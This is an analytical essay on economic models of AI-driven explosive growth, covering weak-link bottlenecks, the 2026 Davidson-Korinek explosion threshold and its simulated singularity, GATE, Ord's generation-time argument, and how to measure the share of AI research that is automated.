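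The comparison is strong evidence against the main model with a fixed automation share. If θ were 1 and computers did even 5 percent of the tasks, a 100-million-fold increase in computing alone would have multiplied effective labour by 2.5, and computers' share of income would not have fallen. The comparison is weaker evidence about AI that keeps learning new tasks, because conventional computers became vastly better at arithmetic and data storage but could not decide which matrix to invert. Jones does not rule out that AI will learn to do this, and thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. However, Jones (2026) explains in the working-paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that machines would have to take over the vast majority of the weak links before growth could accelerate greatly.

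### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines got better at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. The two trends depend on each other. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, because the tasks still done by people would have limited overall productivity.

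The weakest part of this work is the measure of automation, which Jones and Tonetti call heroic. It comes from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over. If automation was actually half as fast as measured, the estimated gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. A lower elasticity matters less. Even at a θ of 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 57 percent of productivity growth.

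They simulate a future economy in which improving machines take over each task in production and research once they can do it more cheaply than people. One version assumes that the pattern in private business since 1950 continues. Growth speeds up because automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, but it reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth.

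In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the US computer industry from 1987 to 2017. Growth starts at 4.2 percent and passes 6 percent by 2030, and if machines eventually take over every task, income becomes infinite around 2060. So Jones and Tonetti also find that a singularity is possible, but it comes more slowly and only after the last weak links are gone.

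Growth in this version is slow mainly because people still do some tasks and machines take time to become cheap enough to do them, not because returns to research are low. One percent more research eventually produces one third of a percent more ideas, but 1 percent more ideas makes machines about 10 percent better. These parameters imply that 1 percent more research eventually makes machines about 3.3 percent better, which is between the 2026 model's returns for software and for chips.

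The main dispute is therefore over when AI will automate tasks. In the faster version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor, replying to their paper in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects at least 30 percent by then, arguing that AI will take over tasks earlier than they consider. The fastest case in their data is the computer industry from 1987 to 2017, but its machines could not learn a new job from written instructions.

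Early growth figures may not show whether tasks that stay human will hold back growth. In the private-business version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, falls to the slow rate at which people improve if people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, and keeps rising gradually if the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

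### Double-digit growth in the next few years

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's capabilities to explode but doubt that output will. They call annual growth above 10 percent in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. They have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

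They accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion. For double-digit growth to happen soon, in their view, five things all have to be true:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

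The second condition is the weak-link argument applied to spending. As AI makes some goods cheap, spending shifts to whatever stays expensive, such as messy jobs, services people want from another person, and scarce physical inputs. The economy's growth rate is an average weighted by spending, so the fast-growing part counts for less and less.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that becomes twice as rich in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it becomes ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. These figures show how large a change double-digit growth would bring, but they are not evidence that a forecast of it is false, since most people in 1800 would have thought today's incomes absurd.

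Korinek and colleagues test whether all five conditions are necessary. They use an elasticity of 0.5 and calculate what would happen to the US economy by 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI. They don't assign probabilities to these scenarios.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labour's tasks performed with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
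| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Gain in the stock of ideas | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth, which supports Moll and Imas's view that such growth takes a great deal of automation in a short time. But automated research contributes almost nothing to that growth. The stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI, so the economy can grow very fast for a few years without explosive growth in technology. A θ of 0.5 does not prevent this because AI takes over tasks so quickly that the bottleneck has little time to form.

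The 15 percent also differs from the growth in the 2026 model. Nearly all of the 15 percent comes from AI spreading to more cognitive tasks and doing them more cheaply. That spread has to slow once AI has reached all cognitive work, which is about 62 percent of employment. The scenarios leave out advances in robotics, which is one reason they stop at 2030.

They also leave out most of the feedback that the 2026 model describes. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, suggests that self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario. But in the scenario model, faster research doesn't make AI better. Korinek and colleagues instead include the effects of self-improvement in the productivity gains they assume. They acknowledge that their model cannot generate the explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe, and that its effects on innovation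 are therefore likely a lower bound. Korinek is an author of both papers, and the two are compatible. The scenario model calculates the effects of a given amount of automation over a few years, while Davidson and colleagues study where the feedback loops lead in the long run.

### The reply from Corollary 4

Davidson and colleagues answer the weak-link objection with Corollary 4, under which a θ below 1 rules out explosive growth only if AI takes over the remaining tasks too slowly. The objection therefore depends on the speed of automation as well as on θ, and the evidence on speed varies enormously. The next table converts that evidence into the yearly fall in the share of tasks that people do. The conversions are not in the sources.

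| Case | Yearly fall in the human share of tasks |
|---|---|
| US private business, 1950 to 2023 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.7% |
| Substantial scenario, mid-2026 to 2030 (Korinek and colleagues) | 2% |
| Extreme scenario, mid-2026 to 2030 (Korinek and colleagues) | 8% |
| Slowest starting pace that could sustain an explosion, with θ = 0.5 and the paper's returns | 9% |
| Pace in Corollary 4, with θ = 0.5 | 52% |
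| METR's software tasks, using Tadepalli's estimates | over 90% |

At the historical pace of automation, the share of tasks done by humans halves about every 40 years, which is far too slow for explosive growth at the growth rates in the calibration. The extreme scenario is close to the slowest pace that would allow it, but automation would have to keep accelerating after 2030 and extend to physical work, which the scenario doesn't include.

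The last row is the best evidence for Davidson and colleagues' reply. It converts the growth of METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli used to estimate the capability returns, into a yearly rate. If AI took over work in general at that rate, automation would easily be fast enough to overcome the bottleneck. But the figure describes what AI can do in tests, while the rows above it describe work that machines actually do, or would do in a scenario. The tests also cover a kind of work that suits AI unusually well.

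The brake is therefore likely to be weakest in software research and strongest in goods production and physical experiments. In the main model, a sector where AI does little simply adds little to the loop sum. Even with θ below 1, fast automation in software research can sustain an explosion in software if the returns there are above 1. The 13 percent threshold, however, requires the chip term to keep its weight, which it can do only if AI keeps taking over chip researchers' tasks, including the laboratory and factory work that people now do by hand.

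## The simulated singularity six years after automation

Davidson and colleagues estimated when an explosion would come by simulating the model. AI initially does none of the work. Then, on a single day, its share of the tasks in each sector jumps to a fixed level and stays there, so everything that follows comes from the feedback loops and from growth already under way.

The dates below are the paper's. The loop sums and growth rates are calculations from the model's equations and starting values.

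| AI's share of software research | AI's share in the other three sectors | Loop sum | Output growth just after the jump | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1.33 | 8% a year | about 6 years |
| 80% | 5% | 1.13 | 8% | 16 years |
| 15% | 15% | 1.13 | 17% | 16 years |
| 20% | 20% | 1.51 | 21% | 9 years |
| 100% | 100% | 7.53 | 93% | 1 year |

The paper's main text swaps the dates for 15 and 20 percent automation. The order shown here comes from the note to the paper's figure and must be right, because more automation can't delay the singularity in this model.

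The simulation measures time from the day of automation, not from today. An earlier draft by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, cites OpenAI's goal of building self-improving AI by March 2028. If AI did all software research from that month, and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, the simulated singularity would occur in early 2034.

A higher loop sum doesn't always bring an earlier singularity. The economy with 20 percent automation everywhere has a higher loop sum than the one in the top row, but it takes three years longer to reach the singularity because most of its loop sum comes from chip research, which responds slowly. If research effort starts to grow faster and there is no parallelization penalty, a technology approaches its new growth rate at a speed of β times its current growth rate. For chips, that is 0.2 × 37 percent,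 or about 7 percent of the remaining gap each year. For software it is 110 percent, which closes about two thirds of the gap within the first year, so software does the most to bring the singularity closer even though chip research does the most to lower the automation threshold.

### The growth that the economy starts with

Davidson and colleagues start the economy on a balanced growth path, with software improving by 110 percent a year and chips by 37 percent, both continuously compounded. With returns to research of 1 in software and 5 in chips, research effort must grow by 110 percent a year in software and 7.4 percent in chips to sustain these rates.

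Human research effort could not grow at the first of those rates for long. At 110 percent a year, the number of software researchers triples annually, and after ten years it is 60,000 times as large. This problem matters less in the six-year scenario, because AI replaces all software researchers on the first day, than in scenarios where people keep doing part of the research.

Given the boom in AI, it is also unclear whether software research is anywhere near a balanced path, as the January 2026 draft acknowledges. If software is currently improving faster than its research effort can sustain, the simulation starts too fast.

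These starting rates imply that AI labour is growing by about 150 percent a year when it enters the economy. Software contributes 110 percentage points, chips contribute 37, and rising output, which pays for more hardware, contributes about 3. Suppose that AI takes over 10 percent of the tasks in every sector. Labour has a weight of 0.6 in production, so AI labour has a weight of 0.06. Replacing workers whose numbers grow by 1 percent a year with AI labour that grows by 150 percent therefore adds 0.06 × 149, or about 9 percentage points, to output growth, which immediately rises from 3 percent to 12 percent.

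At 10 percent automation, the economy is below the 13 percent threshold and never reaches a singularity. The immediate 9-point gain comes entirely from giving a fixed weight in production to something that was already growing extremely fast, not from feedback. If human tasks were a bottleneck, that weight would start to fall at once.

The simulation also requires a value for the amount of AI labour on the first day. Davidson and colleagues set it equal to the human labour it replaces, so only growth rates jump. This choice matters mainly for software research. Ten times as much AI labour would raise goods output by only 7 percent, because AI does just 5 percent of the tasks in goods production. In software research AI does all the work, so ten times as much AI labour would make software improve ten times as fast at first. The singularity would then arrive after about two years instead of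 six, by a rough calculation from the model's equations.

A company that automates its researchers might well be able to run far more AI researchers than it had employees. It might also need most of its computing for experiments, a need the model leaves out. The assumption of equal labour is a neutral starting point, but the data don't support it over the alternatives.

### Year by year

The next table reconstructs the six-year scenario from the model's equations, assuming no parallelization penalty and population growth of 1 percent a year. The reconstruction is approximate, but it reaches the singularity at nearly the same date as the paper's simulation.

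| Years after automation | Yearly growth of output | Yearly growth of chip quality | Output compared with the start | Software compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 37% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 1.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 13% | 45% | 1.2 | 30 |
| 3 | 20% | 53% | 1.4 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 34% | 70% | 1.9 | 400,000 |
| 5 | 81% | 127% | 3.1 | 300 billion |

For the first two years, output grows about as fast as in the fastest-growing economies of the past. Most of the acceleration comes in the last 18 months.

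Software in the simulation improves far beyond the range of existing evidence. The historical rate of threefold a year compounds to about 180,000-fold over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. Simulated software passes that total in the fourth year and must then improve another millionfold in the fifth, with returns to research still at 1. If algorithms have some limit, software would probably reach it before the singularity.

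Output depends heavily on where that limit lies. If software stopped improving at the end of the fourth year, 400,000 times better than at the start, AI labour would grow only as fast as the stock of hardware, and output growth would drop from 34 percent to about 9 percent. The economy would be less than twice its size on the day of automation. With only 5 percent automation in the other sectors, the remaining loop sum is 0.33, so growth would keep falling after that.

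A computer can't simulate infinite output, so the code counts growth above 200 percent a year as a singularity. This threshold makes little difference to the six-year result, because output growth passes 200 percent about halfway through the sixth year and the equations reach infinity a few months later. It affects the one-year result more, because an economy with everything automated starts at 93 percent growth, and that rate only has to slightly more than double to pass the threshold.

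### A slower start

Appendix C of the paper starts the economy on a slower growth path, which pushes the dates back. The length of the delay depends on which rates are lower. If every yearly rate in the model were halved, including depreciation and population growth, the same events would unfold at exactly half speed, so the singularity would come twelve years after automation instead of six.

Slowing one technology at a time has less effect. These results are again rough calculations from the equations and do not come from the appendix. The dates mark when output growth passes 200 percent.

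| Starting point | Date in the scenario with full software automation |
|---|---|
| As in the main simulation | 5.5 years |
| Software improves half as fast | about 7 years |
| Chips improve half as fast, and the hardware stock grows more slowly to match | about 8.5 years |

Chips matter more here, even though software drives the explosion, because with returns of exactly 1, software accelerates only if the stock of hardware grows. On a fixed stock, the software that AI develops keeps growing at its existing rate. The growth rate of software doubles in about 20 months when the stock grows by 40 percent a year, and in about three years when it grows by 22 percent.

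This dependence on hardware would be weaker if returns to software research were above 1 and stronger if they were below 1. The six-year date is therefore much less certain than the simulation's precise starting values make it seem.

### Two thirds of output invested

The simulated economy invests 41 percent of its output in ordinary capital and 25 percent in computing hardware every year, leaving about a third for consumption. Davidson and colleagues call these shares unrealistic.

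They follow from the starting path. For a stock of capital to grow at a steady rate, investment has to cover both the growth and what wears out. The necessary share of output is:

(value of the stock / yearly output) × (growth rate of the stock + depreciation rate)

Ordinary capital in the simulation is worth four years of output and loses 7 percent of its value a year. The share of output invested in it is therefore 4 × (growth + 7 percent), or 41 percent if output grows by about 3.25 percent a year. Computing hardware is worth 0.41 years of output and loses 20 percent of its value a year. The hardware stock grows by about 40 percent a year, the sum of growth in output and growth in chip quality, so the share of output invested in it is 0.41 × (40 percent + 20 percent), or 25 percent.

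In the Cobb-Douglas model, the later path depends on how fast the hardware stock is growing at the start, whatever the stock is worth. The high shares are therefore not the reason the singularity comes so soon. If computing hardware were worth 1 percent of a year's output instead of 41 percent, investing 0.6 percent of output would keep it growing at the same 40 percent. All the dates would stay the same, as long as this much smaller stock could still do the work of the people it replaced. The simulation assumes that it could, but this is an empirical question.

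Actual investment in computing is much closer to 0.6 percent of world output than to 25 percent. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, which introduced the research group's own economic model in 2025, described investing 10 percent of world output in computing as roughly a 50-fold increase, which implies a share of about 0.2 percent at the time. The world's stock of AI computing power has since grown by about 119 percent a year. Better chips account for perhaps 37 points of that growth and rising output for about 3, so the other 79 must come from spending a larger share of output on computing. At that pace, the share would be about half a percent in mid-2026, a fiftieth of the share in the simulation.

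The real hardware stock is thus growing about three times as fast as the simulated one, because investment in computing is rising at a rate that can't last. At that rate, investment would reach a quarter of world output in about five years and all of it within seven. Davidson and colleagues made a similar point about individual AI systems in the January draft. The full cost of building a frontier model has risen about tenfold every two years, and if that continued, a single model in 2028 would cost more than 1 percent of US GDP. They thought this unlikely unless AI raised output enough to pay for it.

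The simulation's hardware growth could be too fast or too slow, depending on when automation happens. If AI took over software research during the investment boom, hardware would at first grow faster than the model assumes. If the boom had ended, growth of the hardware stock could fall below 40 percent for some years, because companies would be replacing many ageing chips with a smaller budget.

### When investment responds to expectations

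*GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model behind the Epoch AI announcement, treats investment differently. It calculates how much it is worth investing at each date, given the later effects of automation, and includes adjustment costs that make very rapid investment more expensive. Spending on computing pays for both training and running AI, and training determines how many tasks AI can do. Automation therefore depends on investment, whereas in the 2026 simulation it happens once and for no stated reason.

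In GATE, investment rises before AI earns much, because the eventual returns are so large. Workers worldwide earn around 50 trillion dollars a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was 25 trillion dollars, or 24 percent of world output.

That figure is almost the same as the 25 percent in the 2026 simulation, but the two are unrelated. The first is the share of output a far-sighted investor would choose to invest, while the second is the share needed to keep a large stock of hardware growing at its initial rate. Neither is close to what investors actually spent. Potlogea and Ho added two reasons for caution, that AI companies might capture only part of the benefits of their research and that there might be a 50 percent chance AI can never do more than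 30 percent of tasks. Together these lowered the optimal level of investment only to about 15 percent of output.

The GATE paper could not determine why real investment is so much lower than in its model. It mentions possible regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism among investors. It also accepts that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The paper treats the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good as evidence that people with money at stake don't expect automation to proceed as it does in the model, although spending has since risen rapidly toward the model's level.

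GATE's growth rates are as startling as the 2026 paper's. Annual growth can exceed 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI can do about 50 to 70 percent of them. GATE produces these rates despite treating human tasks as a bottleneck, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. In the 2026 model, which has no such bottleneck, 30 percent automation everywhere would immediately raise output growth to about 30 percent, by the same calculation as for the 10 percent case.

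The default settings gave growth of 23 percent for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. They therefore added three things that slow growth: the two sources of investor caution and an assumption that people who lose their tasks to AI never move to other ones. With all three, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive (above 30 percent a year, in their usage) around full automation.

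GATE supports the claim that growth could become very fast under partial automation even if some tasks remain bottlenecks. It gives less support to the six-year date, because it has no counterpart to the automation event from which the six years are counted. In GATE, software can't improve very rapidly unless the economy also grows very rapidly. Potlogea and Ho say that an improvement of several orders of magnitude within a year would require the whole economy to grow by about 1,000 percent. In the reconstruction above, by contrast, software improves 30-fold in the third year after automation while output grows by less than a fifth.

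Unlike the 2026 model, GATE also omits growth in general technology, so its results could be too low in that respect. The two models share their most important assumption, that AI is a kind of labour the economy can accumulate by spending money, and anyone who doubts this should doubt both results.

### How the date became the headline

The six-year result came late in the paper's history. In slides from April 2025, Davidson and colleagues asked whether automating AI research is enough for a growth explosion. They presented the explosion condition and the estimates that go into it, but no dates. They listed growth that accelerates without exploding among the topics they did not address.

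The January 2026 draft was retitled *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and still had no simulation. Its abstract emphasised that growth responds sharply as automation approaches the threshold for an explosion, and that doubling long-run growth takes well over half the automation an explosion requires. It added that the effects might be slow at first. The March draft kept the sharp response near the threshold as its headline result.

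The NBER abstract from May reports the simulation's result, a singularity within six years of full software automation, instead of the doubling of growth or the slow beginning. The title now specifies AI research. In January, Davidson and colleagues left bottlenecks to other work, but in the May abstract they state that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. That statement refers to Corollary 4, not to the simulation.

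The January draft was also more cautious about what crossing the threshold would mean. It argued that research productivity could stay roughly constant for a while but not forever, so meeting the condition would realistically imply a "temporary super-exponential growth take-off". It warned that hyperbolic growth need not transform the economy soon, and cited Robin Hanson, who in 2000 used no theory of AI but extrapolated the long acceleration of world growth to project growth above 20 percent a year by 2040.

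In their column, Davidson and colleagues put the 13 percent threshold first and introduce the six-year date only near the end, as an "illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration" that leaves out bottlenecks. That describes the simulation better than the abstract's phrase, "calibrated to trends in AI progress". The starting growth rates come from such trends, but the jump in automation, the 5 percent figure for the other sectors and the amount of AI labour on the first day do not.

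## The time one trip round the loop takes

In the 2026 model, a better algorithm makes every AI worker more productive as soon as it is discovered, and those workers immediately start looking for the next one. Real feedback loops take time. A company has to design and train a new AI system before the system can do research, and a factory has to make a better chip before anyone can use it. Ord calls the time one trip round a loop takes its generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

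Continuous models can often ignore such steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, feedback raises the volume in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, often too close together to hear separately. Forethought's 2025 report on software explosions also treated growth as continuous, while acknowledging that it would really happen in small steps. In AI research, however, one step can take months or years, and Ord shows mathematically that this changes which kinds of growth are possible.

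### The same rule in continuous time and in steps

Suppose an AI system's capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. In continuous time this growth is hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity after one year.

If each improvement takes a full year to build and adds A² when it is ready, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fifth year and 10 trillion in the sixth. This growth is doubly exponential, with the number of digits roughly doubling at every step. But capability is still finite at every date, because only finitely many steps have happened by then and each has added a finite amount. The same is true for any other rule, however fast the gains grow.

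The table adds a case that is not in Ord's paper, with ten steps a year that each add a tenth of A².

| Years | Continuous growth | Ten steps a year | One step a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | | 16,000 | 2 |
| 2 | | more than 10^100 | 6 |

With ten steps a year, capability stays close to the continuous curve for the first six months and then falls behind. The gap is widest shortly before the singularity, when the continuous curve has more and more growth in less time than one step takes. Capability in the stepped version still becomes astronomically large within another year.

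### When infinitely many steps fit into a finite time

A singularity is still possible if the generation times get shorter. Ord proves that one occurs exactly when these times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

The generation time has to fall towards zero, and it has to fall quickly. In the next table, the first step takes one year in both cases.

| Steps completed | Total time if steps take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8... years | Total time if steps take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4... years |
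|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 years | 1.83 years |
| 10 | 1.998 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 | just under 2 years | 7.5 years |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 years | 14.4 years |

If the first step takes one year and each later step takes half as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds two years, so A reaches infinity within two years even if each step adds only 1. If the steps instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, the total time has no upper limit. Only finitely many steps are complete by any given date, so there is no singularity.

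Larger gains per trip can't make up for trip times that shrink too slowly. In Ord's example, a loop that multiplies A by 2^A on every trip never reaches a singularity if the nth trip takes 1/n years. A loop that adds only 1/n to A on the nth trip does reach one, after about a century, if that trip takes 1/n^1.01 years.

Falling doubling times alone therefore don't show that a singularity is coming. In the example with one step a year, the sixth step contains almost 22 doublings, an average of one every 17 days, but the step still takes a year. The falling doubling times in this reference's first table led to a singularity because each improvement could immediately speed up the next.

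### What remains without a singularity

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they have a minimum, and each trip multiplies capability by a constant factor, AI progress starts at the exponential pace of human research and accelerates as AI shortens the trips. It then settles into a much faster exponential pace once the trips can't get any shorter, and levels off as capability approaches some upper limit.

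Such growth could be extremely disruptive. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

Davidson and Korinek, two of the 2026 model's authors, do not expect the model to hold to infinity either. They are among the co-authors of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose supplement explains that models of this kind break down in the limit because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. In the January draft of their paper on the 2026 model, they and their co-authors likewise expected only a temporary period of faster-than-exponential growth.

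Ord's argument thus rules out an endpoint that Davidson and his coauthors never expected the world to reach. But it changes what could end the explosive period, because a minimum generation time could stop growth from accelerating while many ideas remained to be found.

Without a singularity, Davidson and colleagues' six-year result becomes a forecast of very fast growth, and when that growth happens depends on delays the model leaves out.

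Nobody has measured the minimum generation time. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for training.

### From seconds to decades

The shortest loops take seconds. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools) and immediately run the new version. Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same.

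Training a new model takes much longer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says current training runs can take three months or more and identifies them as the most significant slow process in AI research. In early 2025, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. Releases have since become more frequent. OpenAI published an account of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and a system card for GPT-6 Astra in September. But a release doesn't always involve training a new model from scratch, so the gap between releases can be shorter than the generation time.

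Hardware is slower still, because manufacturing and construction cycles typically take years. A new chip design for an existing production line doesn't require a new factory, but a manufacturer still has to make the chips and data centre operators have to install them. Ord says it would take decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on today's chips.

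Working on several generations of models at once doesn't remove the delay. A company can look for new algorithms while its next model trains, but its automated researchers don't improve until that training is complete.

### Whether retraining blocks a software explosion

Forethought concluded that retraining would slow a software explosion but not stop it. Its central estimate, in a rough research note, was that, ignoring retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, a company also has to halve the length of its training runs. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a more capable one in the same time. The pace then doubles after about six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. The effect is larger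 when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling had been enough to double the pace, retraining would raise that to two.

Forethought also built a simple simulation in which AI suddenly takes over all the research. Software at first doubles about once a month. The table shows how many months the simulated software takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, if the first run took 30 days | With retraining, if the first run took 100 days |
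|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with the earlier estimate of 20 percent longer. The 20 percent estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while the simulation starts with long runs and very fast progress. Which result is more relevant depends on how suddenly automation arrives.

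Both calculations leave out the obstacle that Ord describes. The 20 percent estimate assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, so the generation times add up to a finite total. The simulation adds training to an existing system continuously, so an improvement never has to wait for a run to finish. Forethought's analysis therefore supports acceleration for as long as companies can shorten training, but it can't show that a singularity would follow.

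How short a training run can get is unclear. Halving a three-month run seven times would bring it down to about 17 hours. Forethought warns that retraining could slow progress much more if companies can't split training across enough chips to finish it faster. One reason to expect a limit, according to Trammell, is that some computations in a run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can speed up the sequence within each run.

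Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. How far this can go is also unknown. There is no direct evidence of how much slow processes would limit AI progress overall.

The delay starts to matter early in an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that, without other bottlenecks, full automation would make software progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The first doubling in that calculation takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the last, so the third takes 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. To stay on that path, companies would have to shorten their training runs drastically or make most of their gains without new ones.

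### A threshold that depends on the slowest loop

Chip research is the slowest loop in the model and accounts for about two thirds of the loop sum at the 13 percent threshold. The routes through goods production and general research also cannot be completed until new chips are available.

A fixed delay doesn't change the 13 percent threshold. On a path where everything grows at a constant rate, using last year's technology instead of this year's leaves the growth rates unchanged, so steady growth is still possible only if the loop sum is below 1. But if every route has a minimum delay, an economy above the threshold accelerates but never reaches a singularity. This follows from the model's equations but is not a result in the paper.

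The delay also determines how quickly growth accelerates. In the earlier invented economy with 25 percent automation, growth in AI labour passes 100 percent a year in the sixth round of the calculation. That would take a year and a half if each round lasted three months, or 18 years if each lasted three years.

Hardware delays also matter in the six-year simulation, because software there accelerates only if the hardware stock grows. The next table compares the earlier reconstruction of the simulation with two slower cases, both worked out from the model's equations. In the first, the hardware stock keeps growing at its initial 40 percent a year, as if any extra chips that automation makes possible took more than six years to arrive. In the second, AI researchers must also wait three months before they can use each software improvement.

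| Years after automation | Software in the reconstruction, compared with the start | No response from hardware | No response from hardware, and a three-month wait for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 50,000 | 900 |
| 5 | 300 billion | 40 million | 20,000 |
| 6 | infinite | 1 trillion | 1 million |

Neither of the slower cases reaches a singularity, but both still bring enormous change if returns to software research stay at 1. After six years, output is growing by roughly 50 percent a year without the three-month wait and by roughly 20 percent with it. The wait delays a trillionfold improvement in software by about two and a half years.

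If the returns to software research are well above 1, software can accelerate without additional chips, so the main delay is the months a training run takes rather than the years needed to build a factory. An economy that has only just crossed the 13 percent threshold still depends on the slower loop through factories, because software research supplies only about an eighth of its loop sum.

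## How much is automated now and whether progress is speeding up

Davidson and colleagues say that the automation share can be observed and should be tracked. AI companies publish several similar-sounding figures, including the share of code that AI writes and the share of research it leads, but none of them measures f, the automation share in the model's explosion condition.

In the model, f is the percentage by which a sector's effective labour rises when it gets 1 percent more AI labour. Each task counts toward f according to its contribution to the result, not the hours or lines of code it takes. If coding has a weight of 20 percent in software research and AI does nine tenths of it, coding adds only 0.18 to fS, the value of f for software research.

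Under this definition, a lab could estimate f by halving the AI labour available to its researchers, briefly enough that people could not take tasks back from the AI. Effective labour would fall by 9 percent if f were 0.13, by 16 percent if it were 0.26 and by 43 percent if it were 0.8.

Automation is easier to measure through spending. In a competitive market, AI's share of a sector's spending on human and AI labour equals f, or η if human tasks are a bottleneck. For example, a lab that spends $3 billion on researchers and $1 billion on running AI researchers has an fS of 0.25. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. These figures are meant for estimating the returns to research, but they would also give fS. They would understate fS if a lab were so short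 of computing power that it had to ration its researchers' use of AI.

### Software research

The most detailed public figure is Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result.

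The grades run from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work AI does entirely by itself. The scale comes from Epoch AI, which had used it to rate more than sixty AI research tasks. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. No task reached the top grade, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

If fS were 0.26, software research would contribute 0.26 to the loop sum at the paper's returns, and the other sectors would have to supply 0.74 to bring the total to 1. Their coefficients add up to 6.53, so AI would need to do about 11 percent of the tasks in each of those sectors. This calculation is not in the paper. The table shows the results for other values of fS.

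| AI's share of software research | Automation needed in each of the other three sectors | Automation needed if only chip research adds to software |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 26% | 11% | 15% |
| 58% | 6% | 8% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 2% |

Anthropic's 26 percent could correspond to several of these rows. It excludes the further 64 percent or more of the work in which AI collaborated, and includes in full the tasks that a person still had to define and check. If AI does all of the work on tasks it leads and half of the work on tasks where it collaborates, fS is about 0.58. If it does four fifths and a tenth, respectively, fS is about 0.27. Both sets of weights are invented, and we can't tell from Anthropic's grades which is closer.

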